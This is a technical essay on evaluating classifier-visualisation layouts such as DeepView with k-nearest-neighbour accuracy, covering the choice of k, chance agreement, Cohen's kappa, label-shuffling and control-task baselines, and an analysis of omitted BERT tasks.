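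DeepView can come close to this at λ = 0. If the network were completely confident everywhere, and the line between any two inputs of a class stayed inside that class, the distance would be zero within classes and positive between them. The distances would then give UMAP no information beyond the labels. Real networks are less certain, so some structure survives, but Roberts and colleagues found that their λ = 0 layout of the film reviews had lost most of the variation within each class. The mean errors don't reflect this loss, since at λ = 0 they are 1% for all three kinds of encoder, as low as at any other setting.

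The score therefore can't justify keeping λ above 0, so the reasons must come from elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues do it because variation within classes would otherwise be lost. Schulz and colleagues give a mathematical reason. With some ordinary distance in the mixture, any two different inputs are a positive distance apart, as a proper distance requires, and the shortest paths between inputs stay nearby. Choosing the largest acceptable λ serves the same purpose, because it moves the layout as far as possible from the labels-only case while keeping Q_kNN acceptable.

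The score is more useful for catching failures than for confirming that a layout is good. If a layout is built from the network's outputs and still places many images among images with other labels, something went wrong. UMAP may have failed to fit the distances, λ may be too high, or the code may have a bug. The 79.1% for AlexNet is a warning of this sort, and a reader of that picture should be careful with dots near the edges of groups. But if nearly every discriminative layout scores above 95%, then 96.3% should hardly change anyone's opinion of a particular picture, while 60% should change it a lot.

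### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has used DeepView, and the wider idea of building a layout from a classifier's behaviour, with other forms of evaluation. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) searched for inputs on a network's decision boundary by moving an input back and forth between two classes until the network gave each class a probability of one half. They then plotted the resulting inputs with DeepView to check whether they fell in the pale band where the background shows uncertainty.

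On three of their four synthetic datasets, including one of simulated brain images with 5,290 features, the inputs fell where they should. The exception was a dataset of two interlocking spirals. Its inputs have only two features, so the researchers could compute the boundary exactly with SplineCAM. Their search agreed with SplineCAM, but DeepView put the boundary in the wrong place. The straight-line distance may be a cause, because a line between two points on the same spiral arm often crosses the other arm. A check against a known boundary can reveal this kind of error even if the dots group neatly by label.

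In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) build the layout from Shapley values, which they estimate for every input. These values measure how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output by comparing outputs with and without it across many combinations of the other features. They run t-SNE on these values instead of the pixels, then train an inverse projection to colour the background. Inputs that the network classifies for similar reasons should end up close together. On SVHN, a set of almost 100,000 photographs of digits, the digit 3 occupied three separate zones, for light, grey and dark digits, which a layout made from labels alone could not have shown.

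Their main score, map accuracy, is the share of inputs whose predicted label matches the background at their position, so it resembles Q_data more than Q_kNN. When the layout was built from Shapley values instead of pixels, map accuracy rose from 25.3% to 85.4% on SVHN, but fell from 96.8% to 91.8% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 49.4% to 44.4% on four classes of CIFAR-10. Using the classifier's behaviour to place the dots did not guarantee a better score, because map accuracy also depends on how well the inverse projection turns positions back into images.

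On the four CIFAR-10 classes, Watkin and colleagues saw the dots separate more clearly by class, especially deer from cats. Q_kNN would probably have risen as a result, even though the background became less accurate.

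## How the neighbourhood size changes the score

Schulz and colleagues give DeepView's Q_kNN for only one neighbourhood size, k = 5. The same layout can score higher or lower with a different k. A larger k makes the vote less sensitive to a few stray neighbours, which tends to raise the score, but it also brings in dots from further away, which lowers the score for small groups.

### Voting hides mixing

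Suppose 80% of the dots in one region of a layout have the predicted label A and 20% have B, with the two labels scattered at random. A dot's position within the region is then unrelated to its label, and each of its neighbours has an 80% chance of being labelled A.

With k = 1, a dot succeeds if its single neighbour has the same label. An A succeeds with probability 0.8 and a B with probability 0.2, so the expected score is

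0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

With more neighbours, the number of As among them follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j As is C(k, j) · 0.8^j · 0.2^(k−j), where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbours out of k. For odd k, let P_k be the probability that the As have a majority, which is the sum of these terms from j = (k + 1)/2 to k. A dot labelled A succeeds when the As win the vote, and a dot labelled B succeeds when they lose it, so

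expected Q_kNN = 0.8 · P_k + 0.2 · (1 − P_k) = 0.2 + 0.6 · P_k.

For k = 5, the terms for three, four and five As are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277. They add up to 0.942, which gives a score of 76.5%. As k grows, P_k approaches 1 and the score approaches 80%.

| k | A dots that succeed | B dots that succeed | Q_kNN | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 73.8% | 68.0% |
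| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% |

The score rises by 12 points although the region is just as mixed as before. All of the gain comes from the A dots, while the B dots do worse and worse until practically none of them succeeds. The neighbourhood hit stays at 68% because it counts every mismatched neighbour, and the chance of a mismatch is the same at every k. If Q_kNN climbs with k and the neighbourhood hit stays level, mixing is a likely reason. (If the whole layout were like this region, 80% would simply be the share of the larger class, a score that needs no information from the layout.)

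Results by class can reveal the same problem when overall accuracy hides it. For their Fashion-MNIST layout, Huang and colleagues report an overall nearest-neighbour accuracy of 81.8%, using true labels and ten neighbours. Accuracy is 96.0% for trousers and for bags, but 67.6% for coats and 44.2% for shirts, which look alike and overlap in the layout. Shirts probably do worst because other classes outnumber them in much of the overlap, so they lose the vote there even when many of their neighbours are shirts.

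### Small groups run out of members

In a layout with nine dots labelled A and, far away from them, a tight group of three dots labelled B, the classes are perfectly separated and the score is 100% at k = 1. It is still 100% at k = 3, where each B has two Bs and one A as neighbours. At k = 5, each B has two Bs and three As as neighbours, so all three Bs are misclassified and the score drops to 9/12, or 75%. The neighbourhood hit drops less, to (9 · 1 + 3 · 2/5)/12 = 85%.

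With two classes and an odd k, a dot is classified correctly only if at least (k + 1)/2 of its neighbours share its label. A dot doesn't count as its own neighbour, so its class needs at least (k + 3)/2 members, which is four for k = 5, nine for k = 15 and 27 for k = 51. Every dot in a smaller class is misclassified, however good the layout is. If a class consists of several groups that are far apart, each group has to meet this condition separately. A large k therefore lowers the score of a layout that shows small, separate groups within a class, even though such groups are one of the things people want to learn about from the layout.

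The extreme case is a group of one, such as the adversarial ship in DeepView's CIFAR-10 picture. If its nearest dots are correctly classified ships, as the picture suggests, it counts as a failure at every k, even though its isolated position makes it noticeable.

With more than two classes, the most common label can win without a majority. Suppose the group of three Bs has neighbours from several other classes. At k = 5, each B has two B votes. If the other three votes go to A, C and D, B wins. If they split two and one, there is a tie, and if all three go to the same class, B loses. So a group can sometimes need fewer than (k + 3)/2 members, but this may not make much difference in practice, because the nearest outsiders to a small group often belong to the same neighbouring cluster and tend to vote for the same class.

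Having many classes also creates more small ones. With AlexNet's 1,000 classes, the photographs of guitars and pianos may have received a wide range of predicted labels. If the researchers used all of AlexNet's labels, the test would have misclassified every photograph whose label no other photograph shared. Part of the gap between 79.1% and 100% could come from these photographs rather than the layout. Counting the photographs with each label would settle this.

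At the largest possible neighbourhood, k = n − 1, every other dot votes, so the layout has no effect. With two classes of equal size, each dot has n/2 − 1 neighbours with its own label and n/2 with the other, so the wrong label wins by one vote. The score is 0% for every layout, even a perfect one, while the neighbourhood hit is just under 50%.

Together, the two effects can give very different layouts nearly the same score. Consider two large layouts, both with 80% As and 20% Bs. In one, the labels are mixed at random. In the other, the As form one big cluster and the Bs form tight groups of three, and the nearest points outside each group are all As. At k = 3, the mixed layout scores 73.8% and the clustered one 100%. At k = 5, the scores are 76.5% and 80%. At k = 15, they are 79.7% and 80%, so that value of k alone would barely distinguish the layouts.

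### The same k at different sample sizes

The area that k neighbours cover depends on how many dots there are. Suppose n dots fill a square of area 1 evenly. A circle of radius r contains about πr²n of them, so the radius that takes in k neighbours is about

r = √(k / (πn)).

If a straight boundary of length 1 divides the square into two halves, each with a single label, the dots within one neighbourhood radius r of the boundary make up a fraction of about 2r of the total. Only these dots may have neighbours on the other side.

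| Dots (n) | Neighbours (k) | k as a share of n | Radius | Dots within one radius of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 0.073 | 15% |
| 300 | 17 | 5.7% | 0.134 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.018 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 51 | 1.0% | 0.057 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 71 | 1.4% | 0.067 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 1.7% | 0.073 | 15% |

Most dots near the boundary still succeed, because more than half of the circle around each one lies on its own side. At k = 5, roughly one in seven of these boundary dots fails by chance. About 2% of all dots would therefore fail at n = 300, and about 0.5% at n = 5,000, even though this layout separates the classes perfectly.

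Longer boundaries between classes lower the score more. Ten equal patches in two rows of five have internal boundaries that total 5 in length, so a layout of 300 dots that filled them evenly would lose roughly 10%. DeepView's layout of 300 CIFAR-10 images lost only 3.7%, which suggests gaps between many of its groups. Such gaps are common in UMAP layouts, so an evenly filled square is a poor model of the whole layout, though a fair one of the places where two classes touch.

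Adding dots reduces failures at boundaries but not failures from mixing. In the region with 80% As and 20% Bs, the expected score at k = 5 is 76.5% whether there are 300 dots or 5,000. Small groups also grow with the sample, so a group of three in a sample of 300 would have about 50 members in a sample of 5,000. The same classifier and projection method can therefore score higher at k = 5 just because the sample is larger.

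Using the same number of neighbours for every dataset limits comparisons between datasets of different sizes. Huang and colleagues compute the neighbourhood hit with 15 neighbours for datasets that range from 3,259 cells to 40,000 clothing images. Fifteen neighbours are 0.46% of the cells but only 0.04% of the images, so a difference in score between datasets may partly reflect their sizes. Their method can still be compared with UMAP on any one dataset, because both layouts have the same number of dots.

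One common response is to let k grow with n. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (2026) lists k ≈ √n among the classical recommendations for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which gives 17 neighbours for 300 dots and 71 for 5,000. As the table shows, the radius still halves between the two sample sizes, though with a constant k it would shrink to a quarter. Keeping k/n constant would preserve the radius, but the number of neighbours voting would rise from five to 83, which raises the score in the mixed region from 76.5% to 80%. So no choice of k makes a sample of 5,000 fully equivalent to one of 300.

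### Five neighbours in DeepView

DeepView's "standard choice" of k = 5 is one of several values in use, but it is reasonable for 300 CIFAR-10 images. The test set's classes are equal in size and the network is accurate, so each predicted label should have about 30 images, far more than the four that k = 5 can require. A vote among five neighbours can also outweigh one or two strays. For this sample, k = 51 would be a poor choice, because even a perfect layout would have a neighbourhood hit of at most 29/51, or 57%, for a class of 30.

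DeepView also has a second neighbourhood size, which affects the layout itself. UMAP gives every input its own distance scale, chosen so that a set number of nearest inputs influence where its dot goes. Schulz and colleagues set this number to 30 in all their experiments. The k in Q_kNN only affects how one scores the finished layout.

UMAP's neighbourhood size and the k used for scoring don't need to be equal, but it helps to know both. UMAP builds the layout to keep each image near about 30 others, and Q_kNN then uses the labels of the five dots that ended up closest. A high score at k = 5 doesn't show whether the rest of those 30 also share the image's label. With about 30 images per class, they can't all share it, since each image has only about 29 others with its label. For a predicted class of ten images, at least 21 of the 30 neighbours must come from other classes. UMAP gives distant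 inputs less weight, so this need not ruin the layout, but a small class can have too few members both when the layout is built and when it is scored.

Huang and colleagues built layouts of Fashion-MNIST using 5, 15 and 30 neighbours, with five runs for each setting, and got the best scores with 5. They note that the neighbourhood hit is a very local measure, so it may favour layouts that concentrate on very near neighbours. But ankle boots, sandals and sneakers also looked more clearly separated with 5 neighbours than with 30.

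*A general framework for adaptive nonparametric dimensionality reduction* (2025) instead chooses the number of neighbours from the data. It compares an adaptive version of locally linear embedding with the ordinary version at 5 to 50 neighbours, in steps of five. For one dataset the adaptive version chose close to 50 neighbours on average, so the paper extended the comparison to 70. Stopping at 50 could have made the adaptive version look better than it was if the ordinary version did best with more than 50 neighbours.

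### Scores at several values of k

One way to deal with the score's dependence on k is to compute it for several values of k. *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2025), a study of whether misleading layouts can score well, uses 1, 7, 21 and 51 neighbours for the neighbourhood hit and other local scores. It takes at most 5,000 points from each of six datasets, so even the largest neighbourhood covers only about 1% of a 5,000-point sample. The paper groups its main results by score, projection method and dataset, so a reader can't easily tell how much k mattered.

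Machado and colleagues also doubt that neighbourhoods of k points can describe everything that people see in a scatter plot. Viewers notice shapes at many scales, such as a long thin cluster or a ring, but a neighbourhood is only a set of nearby points. Using several values of k covers several scales but doesn't measure shape.

*SPreV* (2025) reports ten nearest-neighbour accuracies for each layout and chooses the values of k according to the size of each dataset. *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* (2025), a paper on combining several layouts, recommends using a wide range of reasonable values when nothing is known about the data, and preferring settings that do well across the range. The advice concerns a score for how well a layout preserves neighbours, but the reasoning applies equally to label agreement.

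Scores computed at many values of k form a curve. Roberts and colleagues compare two models' layouts by plotting the share of neighbours the layouts have in common at each k. This overlap grows with k even for unrelated layouts, and reaches 100% when the neighbourhood includes every other dot, so they also compute a version that subtracts the overlap expected by chance. They take the k at which the corrected curve peaks as the end of the "local" range, and average the overlap up to that point. For Q_kNN, however, they report only k = 5.

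*SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) puts the fraction of nearest neighbours on the horizontal axis instead of k. Its method places inputs close together if the same simple model can imitate the classifier on all of them. The paper tests a layout by applying each dot's simple model to the dot's neighbours and averaging the error. A good layout keeps this error low as the neighbourhood grows. The paper also uses these curves to choose the overall size of the layout, which determines how many dots effectively share a model. Using a fraction lets datasets of different sizes share an axis, but a vote by 83 neighbours still differs from a vote by five, as the mixed region showed.

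Plotting Q_kNN against k can show why a score is high or low. When the classes are mixed, the curve rises, as in the first table, while the neighbourhood hit stays level. With two classes, the dots in an isolated group of m are classified correctly up to k = 2m − 3 and misclassified from k = 2m − 1, so a sudden drop at k = 5 suggests groups of three and a drop at k = 19 suggests groups of ten. If the curve is high and flat over a wide range of k, the groups are large and fairly pure.

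DeepView's published accuracy of 96.3% at k = 5 means that 11 of the 300 images failed, but the score doesn't show whether they were strays inside large groups, images near boundaries, or members of groups that were too small. Computing the score at k = 1, 3, 9 and 15 would help distinguish these cases and take almost no extra time, since the distances between dots don't change.

The right-hand end of the curve is less useful because, as k approaches n − 1, the score depends more on the sizes of the classes and less on the layout. An average over all possible values of k would give a lot of weight to these large neighbourhoods. It is better to keep k well below the size of the smallest class that matters.

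### Neighbourhoods that adapt to each point

Any fixed k may be too large for a group of three points and too small to average out noise in a crowded region. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) makes the general point that the number of observations needed for a good local estimate can vary substantially between regions. Researchers have therefore developed many classifiers that choose k separately for each point. The rule in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) uses more neighbours where the labels are noisy. It performed about as well as an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with the best single k, and sometimes better.

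These rules are designed to predict labels well, not to measure a layout. In the mixed region, using more neighbours makes predictions more accurate, so a rule that maximises accuracy would choose a large k and raise the score from 68% towards 80%. In the example with nine As and three Bs, it would choose k = 1 or 3 and report 100%. Each layout would be scored at the k that gives it the highest score. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* warns of a related problem, that learning k separately for each point can overfit the leave-one-out labels.

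Choosing the neighbourhood by distance avoids this problem, as long as the choice doesn't use the labels. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) sets k from the number of points within a fixed radius of the point to be classified. *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* also considers neighbourhoods based on distance, because an outlier's k nearest neighbours can be too far away to be meaningful. In the nine-and-three example, if all the dots within a moderate radius voted, only the other two Bs would vote on each B, and the score would be 100%.

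Unlike Q_kNN, a score with a fixed radius changes when someone enlarges the layout, so the radius has to be relative to the layout's size. Some dots may have no neighbours within the radius. Anyone reporting the score would need to say how many such dots there are and whether they count as failures, since leaving them out could remove the unusual inputs that a viewer wants to find.

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, avoid choosing k. For each point, they rank the neighbours by distance and record the rank of the first one with a different label. They divide this rank by the size of the point's class, so a value of 1 means every other member of the class is nearer than the first outsider. They then examine the distribution of these values within each class. Mostly high values indicate one compact cluster, mostly low values indicate a class broken into pieces, and an even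 spread indicates overlap with other classes.

Kotyan and colleagues apply this calculation to a network's internal representation of the data because they worry that t-SNE and UMAP distort neighbourhoods. It works equally well on the dots of a layout and their predicted labels. In the nine-and-three example, every dot gets the maximum value of 1, which correctly shows that the classes are separate. In the mixed region, the nearest B to an A is at rank 5 on average, and the nearest A to a B is at rank 1.25, so the values are very low in any class of reasonable size.

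The weakness of this measure is its sensitivity to a single stray point. If one B landed in the middle of an isolated group of 100 As, it would become the first outsider for all of them, and their average value would fall from 1 to less than 0.5. Q_kNN at k = 5 would hardly change, because only the stray would fail. Someone looking for a planted backdoor would want to see the stray, while someone who wants an overview of the classes may prefer to ignore it.

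### What to report

A report of a score should state k, the number of dots, the number of dots with each predicted label, and whether all neighbours have equal votes. For a layout made with UMAP, it should separately state the number of neighbours used to build the layout. Huang and colleagues use 15 neighbours for the neighbourhood hit, but ten neighbours with weighted votes for accuracy, so the limit that connects the two measures doesn't apply to their MNIST figures of 0.922 and 0.813. These figures are still surprising, because the nearest ten neighbours would normally match at least as often as the nearest 15. Readers need to know the settings to see what needs explaining.

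When two layouts show the same inputs with the same predicted labels, their k-nearest-neighbour accuracy and neighbourhood hit can be compared at several values of k, such as 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The range should be fixed before anyone looks at the scores. If one layout leads at every k tested, the choice of k doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on k, and it is more informative to report where each layout leads than to name a winner at one k.

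Layouts with different numbers of dots need an extra step. To compare a layout of 5,000 dots with one of 300, one can draw 300 dots at random from the larger layout, keep their positions, and compute the score among them. Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of chance. For a given k, neighbourhoods in both layouts then have the same number of voters and cover the same share of the dots. Groups in the larger layout also shrink in proportion. A group of 50 among 5,000 dots becomes a group of about three, which is too small to fill a neighbourhood at k = 5, as a group of the same proportion would be in the smaller layout.

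## Chance agreement, unequal classes and control runs

A k-nearest-neighbour accuracy of 90% can be excellent or no better than chance, depending on how many dots have each predicted label. Chance agreement is the score a layout would get if it carried no information about the labels. It is about 10% with ten equally common labels, but much higher when one label dominates, because most neighbours of any dot then have that label.

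If 90% of the predicted labels are A, 10% are B, and the dots lie at random positions, the expected score at k = 1 is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The binomial calculation for mixed regions gives 89.3% at k = 5, and the score approaches 90% as k grows. A score of 90% at k = 5 would therefore give almost no information about this layout.

Chance agreement also matters when interpreting low scores. Ordinary UMAP scores 18.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10% because the ten predicted labels should be about equally common. With 300 images, the standard error at chance level is 1.7 percentage points, so 18.3% is almost five standard errors above chance. The pixel distances therefore contain some information about the network's labels, but too little to make a useful picture.

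### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Balanced accuracy is the share of dots that succeed, computed separately for each predicted label and then averaged over the labels. In the random 90/10 layout at k = 5, 99.1% of the A dots and 0.9% of the B dots succeed, so the balanced accuracy is 50%. With C labels, a random layout has an average balanced accuracy of 1/C for any class sizes and any k, because every vote has exactly one winner and so the labels' chances of winning add up to 1.

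Balanced accuracy gives a label with five dots as much weight as a label with 200, even though a single stray dot changes the smaller label's accuracy by 20 percentage points. It is therefore best read alongside the number of dots per label.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for measuring how well two raters agree, instead subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Here one "rater" is the classifier and the other is the vote of the neighbours:

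κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ_c p_c · q_c.

The observed agreement p_o is Q_kNN. For each label c, p_c is the share of dots with that predicted label and q_c is the share of dots whose neighbours vote for it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Take a layout of 200 dots:

| | Neighbours vote A | Neighbours vote B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label A | 173 | 7 | 180 |
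| Predicted label B | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The labels and votes agree for 186 of the 200 dots, or 93%. Both are split 90/10, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.11/0.18 = 0.61. Accuracy is 96.1% for A and 65% for B, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80.6%. About a third of the B dots lie among As, which is not apparent from the 93% agreement alone.

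Kappa's chance level of 82% is lower than the 89.3% that a random layout would score at k = 5. In a random layout the neighbours' majority vote would almost never be B, but here it is B for 10% of the dots, and kappa calculates its chance level from those votes. Using 89.3% as the chance level in the same formula would give 0.34 instead of 0.61. Either chance level is defensible, but anyone reporting the result has to state which one they used.

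Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of observed error to chance error, here 1 − 0.07/0.18. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same form to test what language models encode about geography, but replaces the chance error with the average error over ten random permutations of the targets. So a researcher can measure the chance level instead of deriving it from a formula.

The chance level is easy to get wrong when classes are unequal. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trains small classifiers to read a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from its internal states, and gives chance as 25% for four options. But of the 191 correct answers, 71 are A, 70 are B, 27 are C and 23 are D, so always answering A would be right 37% of the time. The paper's comparison run uses random answers drawn evenly from the four options, so a classifier that had learned only to answer A could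 beat it by about 12 points. This is too small to explain the main positive result, a lead of more than 25 points.

### The tasks missing from the BERT average

Chance agreement probably produced a perfect score in the BERT experiments. For frozen encoders at λ = 1, the published mean error of 27% covers only the tasks on which the classifier did better than random. Roberts and colleagues don't name those tasks, but their appendix gives the errors task by task:

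| Task | What the classifier decides | Classifier accuracy | Q_kNN error, λ = 1 | Q_kNN error, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Is a film review positive? | 0.80 | 36.8% | 0% |
| QQP | Are two questions equivalent? | 0.70 | 28.0% | 0% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.70 | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 0.47 | 32.8% | 8.8% |
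| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.56 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatically acceptable? | 0.74 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |

The first four errors at λ = 1 average exactly 27%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, matching the published figures. No other selection from the seven tasks gives both the published 27% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 0.8. The omitted tasks therefore appear to be RTE, CoLA and MRPC, which had the three lowest errors.

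This inference from the tables assumes that the Q_kNN table for frozen encoders lists the tasks in the same order as the paper's other tables. The errors for the coloured background support it, since those for SST2, QQP, QNLI and MNLI also average 31%, matching the published mean. The figures come from the 2024 preprint and may differ from those in the version that Roberts and colleagues published in a 2026 conference volume.

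MRPC shows why it was sensible to leave such tasks out. The classifier's accuracy is 0.68 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.41. A model that always gave the more common answer and was right 68% of the time would have an F1 score of 0.81 for that answer and 0 for the other, an average of 0.405. The reported figures therefore fit a model that almost always gives one answer. If every dot has the same predicted label, every vote is correct in any layout, and the Q_kNN error for MRPC is indeed 0 at all six values of λ. Kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero), so readers could at least see that there was nothing to measure.

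RTE fits the same explanation less clearly. An accuracy of 0.56 is poor for a question with two answers, and an error of 3.2% means only eight of the 250 dots failed.

The omission of CoLA is harder to explain. The classifier's Matthews correlation on this task, a measure of quality that is 0 for random or constant answers, is 0.37. That is clearly better than random, so the stated rule should have kept the task in. If the classifier often predicted both labels on CoLA, an error of 1.2% at λ = 1 would be impressive, and omitting the task made the frozen embeddings look worse than they are. Counting the predicted labels in the sample would show how often the classifier used each one.

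Those counts also matter for the tasks in the average. On SST2, the frozen encoder's layout at λ = 1 has an accuracy of 63.2%. If the classifier labelled half of the reviews positive, chance is 50% and the layout is about four standard errors above it. If it labelled 70% of them positive, a random layout would score 63.5% at k = 5, so the result is no better than chance. This problem is much less likely to affect the fine-tuned encoders' scores of about 98%, because their classifiers are too accurate to be giving every input the same label.

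### Shuffling labels over a fixed layout

A researcher can measure chance agreement by shuffling the predicted labels among the dots, without moving the dots, and recomputing the score. Repeating this many times gives the chance level and its spread for that layout, k, tie rule and set of class sizes. Each repeat is quick because the neighbours stay the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the study of neural networks, gives the usual formula for turning such runs into a p-value:

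p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffled runs. With 100 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

One can also shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to tell successful from unsuccessful internal states of a language model. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could score well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 classifiers in the main results still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

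For a layout, the equivalent would be to shuffle predicted labels only among images with the same true label. Each true class would keep the same number of mistakes, but they would fall on different images. If the real Q_kNN is clearly higher than in these runs, the layout shows something about which images the network gets wrong, beyond their true classes. For an accurate network, the result would depend on few images, such as the about 25 expected to be misclassified in a sample of 300 from CIFAR-10.

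Shuffling the labels over a fixed layout is a fair test of ordinary UMAP, which never used the labels, but it is too weak for a layout fitted to them. For the ten-class layout made from labels alone, Q_kNN is 100% and the shuffled runs score about 10%, so 100 runs give a p-value of 0.0099. This would be true even if the classifier had assigned its labels at random. The test would correctly find that the layout and the labels are related, but the researcher already knew that from building the layout.

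The solution is to shuffle the labels first and then refit the projection. Researchers do this routinely with partial least squares, a projection method that uses the outcome to choose its directions. *Dissimilarity based Partial Least Squares (DPLS) for genomic prediction from SNPs* predicts a trait from genetic variants and fits a new model to each of 5,000 random permutations of the trait values. *RV144 HIV-1 vaccination impacts post-infection antibody responses* refits its projection to 200 permutations of the treatment groups and compares balanced accuracies. The rerun should repeat every step that used the labels, which for DeepView includes choosing λ.

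Both papers measure accuracy with cross-validation, so a model that has merely memorised shuffled labels should fail. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this failure in small classifiers that read one of three labels from a language model's internal states. With real labels, their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models. After retraining on shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332, almost exactly one third. But Q_kNN scores the same dots that the projection arranged, so a projection refitted to shuffled labels might still score close to 100%. That score would measure how well the procedure can group arbitrary labels.

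### Control tasks and random classifiers

The idea of measuring how well a method handles arbitrary labels comes from work on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal representation. If a probe succeeds, the representation may contain the property in a usable form, or the probe may have learned the task by itself.

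To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence. They drew the tags at roughly their real frequencies, so the class sizes stayed similar. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

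On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors also reached 96.3% on real tags.

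DeepView at a small λ may resemble the probe with the hidden layer, since it can probably group the inputs by almost any set of labels. The control for this has to be another classifier, because DeepView's distance needs class probabilities at points between the inputs, and a shuffled list of labels doesn't provide them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two control classifiers. One had the original architecture with random weights. The other was trained on randomly permuted labels until it matched more than 95% of them, although it did no better than guessing on test images. Some saliency methods gave very different maps for the control networks. Others, including Guided Backpropagation, gave almost the same map after the weights had been randomised, so their maps can't help debug the trained model.

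For DeepView, the network trained on permuted labels is probably the better control. A network with random weights often gives similar probabilities to every input, so the discriminative distances between inputs are small, and it may give nearly every image the same label. The network trained on permuted labels can be as confident as the real one on its training images. A researcher would draw layouts of training images for both networks, choose λ by the same rule, and compare the scores. If the real network scored 96% and the control 95%, the procedure would give nearly the same score to any confident classifier. If the control scored 60%, the real network's classes would be much easier to arrange on a plane than arbitrary groups.

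A high control score would mean that Q_kNN can't be used to distinguish a network that has learned something general from one that has memorised noise. It would not mean that DeepView had failed, because a picture of a network with arbitrary groups ought to show arbitrary groups. Following Adebayo and colleagues, one should also check that the picture changes, for example by counting how many neighbours each image keeps between the two layouts.

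Randomly initialised networks can do surprisingly well on real tasks, which matters for the BERT results at λ = 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from each layer of BERT, and compared them with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In a repeat of the experiment with parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out from the copies. The comparison measures how much training adds, so the other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the input and survives random processing.

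The frozen encoders partly serve as this kind of control for fine-tuning. Their much higher error at λ = 1 means the input text and BERT's general training can't explain all of the agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of classifiers also predict different labels and the averages cover different tasks.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random word tags. By the usual rule, this made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. Random word tags are easy to recover from a representation that identifies words well, so a high control score may come from the representation as well as the probe. Similarly, a classifier with random weights may divide images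 by brightness, and even ordinary UMAP could group those labels well.

*Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a language model's internal states reveal which benchmark questions the model saw in training. Besides a run with random labels, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the seen and unseen questions. For a layout of images, the comparison could be a classifier that uses simple measures such as average colour. If it predicts the network's labels nearly as well as the neighbours do, the layout may show little more than colour.

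### Accuracy in the original space

The third control is the log ratio from *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation*, which compares the layout's accuracy with that of the original data. The paper treats a log ratio closer to zero as better, whether it is positive or negative, so a layout that separates the classes more cleanly than the original data scores worse than one that leaves the accuracy unchanged. This standard is reasonable for ordinary projections but not for DeepView, where the size of the ratio shows how much using the network's outputs changed the layout.

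If the network's labels had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 30% in pixel space, for example, the log ratio would be −0.49 for ordinary UMAP, which scored 18.3%, and +1.17 for DeepView, which scored 96.3%. Ordinary UMAP would then have lost some of the agreement present in pixel space, while most of DeepView's agreement would have come from the network's outputs.

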